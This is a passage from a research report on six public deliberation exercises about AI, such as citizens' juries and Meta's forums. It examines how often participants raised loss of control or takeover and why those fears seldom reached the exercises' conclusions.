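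This imbalance comes partly from the standard of proof. A single line from a talk can show that organisers supplied a risk. Showing that a participant raised it would require a record of every earlier talk, handout and answer, and no convenor's report includes them all. The lack of proven participant-raised mentions therefore reflects incomplete records more than a failure by participants to raise these risks.

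The total also depends on how mentions are classified. The Singapore Consensus's broader definition of loss of control includes people passively ceding control. It could therefore cover the ICO's jurors who expected doctors to defer to machines, the People's Panel's worry about reliance on AI, and the fear of lost autonomy at Meta's forum on glasses. The count would then rise from two exercises to five. It would also be harder to say that none of these concerns reached the conclusions, since several conclusions include requests for human oversight. A stricter reading that treats the Birmingham question as only about ethics would lower the count from two to one.

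### The risks that recurred

The next table shows how many of the six exercises recorded each of the more familiar worries, whoever raised them.

| Risk | Exercises | No clear record in |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 6 | None |
| Loss of privacy | 5 | ICO juries |
| Lack of accountability | 5 | Meta's forums |
| Wrong decisions | 4 | People's Panel, Meta's forums |
| Lost jobs | 3 | ICO juries, Biometrics Council, Meta's forums |
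| Loss of human contact | 3 | ICO juries, Biometrics Council, Meta's forums |
| Loss of control or takeover | 2 | ICO juries, Biometrics Council, People's Panel, Meta's forums |

Some of these figures could be higher. Wrong decisions would appear in all six if wrong answers from chatbots counted. Loss of human contact would appear in four if one Council member's wish for staff with some empathy counted. The ICO's juries are included under accountability because its *Project explAIn* (2019) reports that jurors wanted explanations partly so that people could challenge a decision.

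The order is a poor guide to what people feared most. A worry that people keep returning to probably matters more to them than one they were asked about in a questionnaire. Bias comes first partly because organisers kept asking about it, as Chang and colleagues did in their questions about chatbots. Job losses come near the bottom, yet the Royal Society's participants raised them repeatedly, even though the dialogue largely left employment aside. The RSA asked its jurors about effects on existing workers in the recruitment case, but they worried about jobs throughout the exercise.

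Participants raised loss of control in two exercises, though it was on neither agenda. It had less effect on the conclusions than unemployment did. Fears about unemployment appeared in the Royal Society's closing findings and in the RSA jury's fuller list of conditions, while the questions about control appeared in neither. There are four plausible reasons for this, and none of them fits all six exercises.

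### A question that left no room

The ICO's juries are the best example of a question that left no room for loss of control or extinction, since jurors could only choose between three systems of fixed accuracy. Even Allan Tucker, the extra witness who joined for the four cases, spoke about what kind of explanation each system might give. An oversight panel reviewed the design and materials for balance, but it would have had little reason to object that nobody discussed a risk outside the question jurors were asked.

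Organisers know about this problem. In a comparison of methods at the end of its report, the RSA warns that convenors often frame a jury's subject from the top down, and that the result "may not be the most pertinent questions to the participants". The warning is about juries in general, but it applies reasonably well to the RSA's own. Kennedy and colleagues cite it in their study of a citizens' jury on data.

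The same comparison suggests seven questions for later exercises, all about the use of AI by public services and other institutions. Their subjects include social care, classrooms, criminal justice and a right to withdraw from automated public services. Someone who feared losing control of AI altogether would have had as much trouble fitting that fear into these exercises as into the first one.

This explanation fits the People's Panel worst, because its task was to give a verdict on AI, which excluded almost nothing, and its programme included a summit on this risk. It also doesn't fit the RSA's jury well, because the jury's question was about automated decisions, but jurors still asked about the Terminator. A narrow question seems more likely to keep a subject out of a jury's conclusions than out of its discussions.

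### A briefing that answered the worry

Of all the exercises, the RSA's jury supports this explanation most clearly. Jurors asked about general AI, heard that it was at least decades away, and in some cases became less afraid of it after trying a few clumsy products.

Kennedy and colleagues offer unusually detailed evidence of how far a witness can influence a jury, from the one-day jury they held in 2019. Their 12 jurors drew up criteria for data-driven systems that people could trust. The jurors wrote a first list before hearing any witness and revised it afterwards, so the researchers could see what the testimony had added. The researchers also recorded and transcribed the day, and at set points they asked jurors to write down their feelings on numbered notes so that they could follow each person's mood.

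The first witness, one of the researchers, described five benefits and five risks. The last risk was that people would defer to a system because it looked objective and scientific. Most of the questions that followed were about this risk. Jurors then added six criteria to their list, four of which came directly from this risk, including that data systems should always have human oversight. They had mainly discussed what the systems do before the talk, and afterwards they also discussed how the systems reach decisions.

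The talk helped shape one of the jurors' final recommendations but did not simply replace their own opinions. When they ranked all 17 criteria at the end of the morning, none of the new ones was in the top five. By the end of the day, however, the five criteria they agreed on included human fail-safes, one of the ten items on a witness's list.

Kennedy and colleagues also cite earlier research on juries about wind farms, which found that experts sometimes have "too much influence" on how participants see an issue. They would still use juries, but they want researchers to openly acknowledge the influence of both experts and facilitators. They include facilitators because their own had put the jurors' ideas into words for the list.

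This is good evidence that a witness can add a subject to a jury's conclusions, but weaker evidence about how often that happens. There was no second jury with a different witness, only 12 people took part, and the researchers were judging their own influence. Their comments on the ICO's emphasis on accuracy and the RSA's warning about top-down framing add little independent support, because they repeat what those organisers had already said.

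Still, the result helps show why witnesses' omissions matter. None of the five risks in that first talk concerned what the technology might later become, although one juror had already said of systems that score people, "in the future it scares me what it could become". If the talk had covered the risk of a system that nobody could stop, the jurors might well have written a criterion about it.

Members of the People's Panel almost certainly heard a report on loss of control but wrote nothing about it, so hearing about a risk is not always enough to prompt participants to raise it. They heard the report from a recording, whereas the jurors in 2019 could question their witness in the room and spent most of that time on the risk that interested them. Time with a knowledgeable person may matter as much as hearing the risk mentioned.

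Information also doesn't always reassure people. Tennison and Davies write that AI became "less magical" to the People's Panel as members learned the limits of current systems. But after the 2019 jurors' first discussion of benefits and risks, before any witness had spoken, none reported feeling more positive than at the start, and those who had arrived with strong doubts had stronger ones. People from industry told the ICO that very detailed explanations could increase distrust or fear by revealing how complicated the systems were. The kind of information seems to matter more than the amount, because examples of AI's limits, such as a poor imitation of Harry Potter, calm people and a list of risks does not.

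The ICO also recognised that a public education campaign that dwelt on the benefits of AI might make automated decisions seem so normal that people stopped questioning them, and that one that dwelt only on the risks would be just as harmful. It wanted any such campaign to draw on a range of voices. The RSA's jurors heard a range of voices on automated decisions but, as far as the record shows, not on general AI.

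This explanation fits the Biometrics Council worst. There is no record of members raising runaway AI or of any speaker dismissing it, so a briefing is unlikely to have talked members out of fearing it.

### Other worries mattered more

The People's Panel is the best support for the idea that participants cared more about other things. It was the only exercise in which members almost certainly heard specialists' views on loss of control and could then recommend whatever they liked, and they chose other subjects. They did ask to hear more about AI as a weapon of mass destruction, so they were willing to mention catastrophes. But with one short report in a crowded day, it is hard to tell whether they lacked interest or time.

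Some of the Royal Society's participants feared a "slippery slope", in which people would accept machine learning in one area of life and then find it in nearly all of them. Ipsos MORI notes that the public often argues this way about new technology. In an earlier discussion about linking data, people had worried that it would end in a giant database. This kind of argument could end with humanity losing control, but the participants in 2016, who were looking well ahead without prompting, foresaw a duller life in which people lost pleasures such as driving and reading poetry.

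Earlier figures that Ipsos MORI cites are consistent with this. In a 2014 survey, 72% of people favoured using robots for military purposes, but only 18% favoured using them to care for the elderly and 14% to care for children. If fear of machines escaping control had guided these answers, support would surely have been lower for military robots than for care robots. Views may differ for autonomous robots, since respondents to the Royal Society's own survey were most negative about military robots that make their own decisions.

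People also find it easier to care about what they can picture. The RSA's jurors used stories from their own lives to make sense of the technology. The RSA found that abstract talk of data meant little to them, and that they became much more emotionally involved once they saw its effects on real people. Most people have applied for a job or waited for a doctor, but even someone who thinks an AI takeover is quite likely has no story to tell about one, because nobody has lived through it.

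However, the RSA's jury fits this explanation worst, because six of its 13 technical questions were on this subject, and people do not usually ask that many questions about something that doesn't interest them. The proportion falls to six of 41 if one counts all the jurors' questions that the RSA printed, leaving aside follow-ups. The other 28 were about the law, transparency, explanations and accountability, including who had decided that society needed these systems and who was profiting.

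About one question in seven was about control, a small but not negligible share for a jury that had met to discuss automated decisions. The RSA sorted the questions by topic and later sessions had their own themes, so the order of the boxes doesn't prove that interest in control faded.

### The report left it out

The report on Meta's 2023 chatbot forum seems the most likely to have left out mentions of these risks, because Chang and colleagues' chapters on the proposals include almost nothing of what the more than 1,500 participants said. The later report on Meta's AI glasses forum does summarise the discussions, so omission is less of a concern there.

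The count covers the ICO's juries only partly. It uses the ICO's own report and van der Veer and colleagues' paper, but not the full breakdown of jurors' responses, which the ICO says is in a separate report by the firm Citizens' Juries c.i.c. If that breakdown mentions loss of control or extinction, the ICO's row in the table would change. The ICO also says that the witnesses' presentations, the scenarios and the questions put to jurors are freely available.

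The RSA's jury fits this explanation worst. The executive summary of the RSA's report quotes the Terminator question, slightly shortened, as one of four examples of jurors' technical questions, and says that some of these "cut immediately to the ethical heart of the matter". An organisation that wanted to spare its funder, an AI company, or to make its jurors look sensible would have left that out. However, the report does not go on to say what the jurors thought of the answer they got.

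Omission also needn't be deliberate. An editor who has ten pages of notes on recruitment for a report on automated decisions will cut a stray remark about robots first. A narrow question can therefore remove a subject at two stages, when participants decide what is worth saying and when an editor decides what is worth printing. It's often impossible to tell from the published record alone which of these happened.

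### What the count cannot show

Six exercises are too few to show reliably how often public dialogues on AI end with a recommendation about loss of control. If one in five of all such dialogues did, there would still be about one chance in four that a random draw of six included none. These six were also not a random draw, since five took place in the United Kingdom and the sixth is a company's series about its own kind of product.

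The organisers also influenced one another. A policy adviser from the Royal Society introduced the RSA's jurors to AI. The ICO used a question from the RSA's survey to select its jurors, and took part in one of the RSA's sessions. The Ada Lovelace Institute ran the Biometrics Council and later helped to fund the People's Panel. Organisers who share methods and speakers are likely to have similar ideas about which risks should be discussed, so six similar results from them are weaker evidence than six from unconnected organisers would be.

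Most of the transcripts are unpublished, so "no mention recorded" in the table means only that the published reports contain no mention. A single remark in the notes could move an exercise to a different column.

The briefing packs may be incomplete too, which matters more for working out who raised a risk than whether it came up. The RSA's jurors heard 24 witnesses, and the report gives only a small part of what they said. Members of the People's Panel went to public events where speakers could say anything. If one of those witnesses or speakers mentioned loss of control or extinction, even in passing, a worry that looks like the public's own may have come from an expert.
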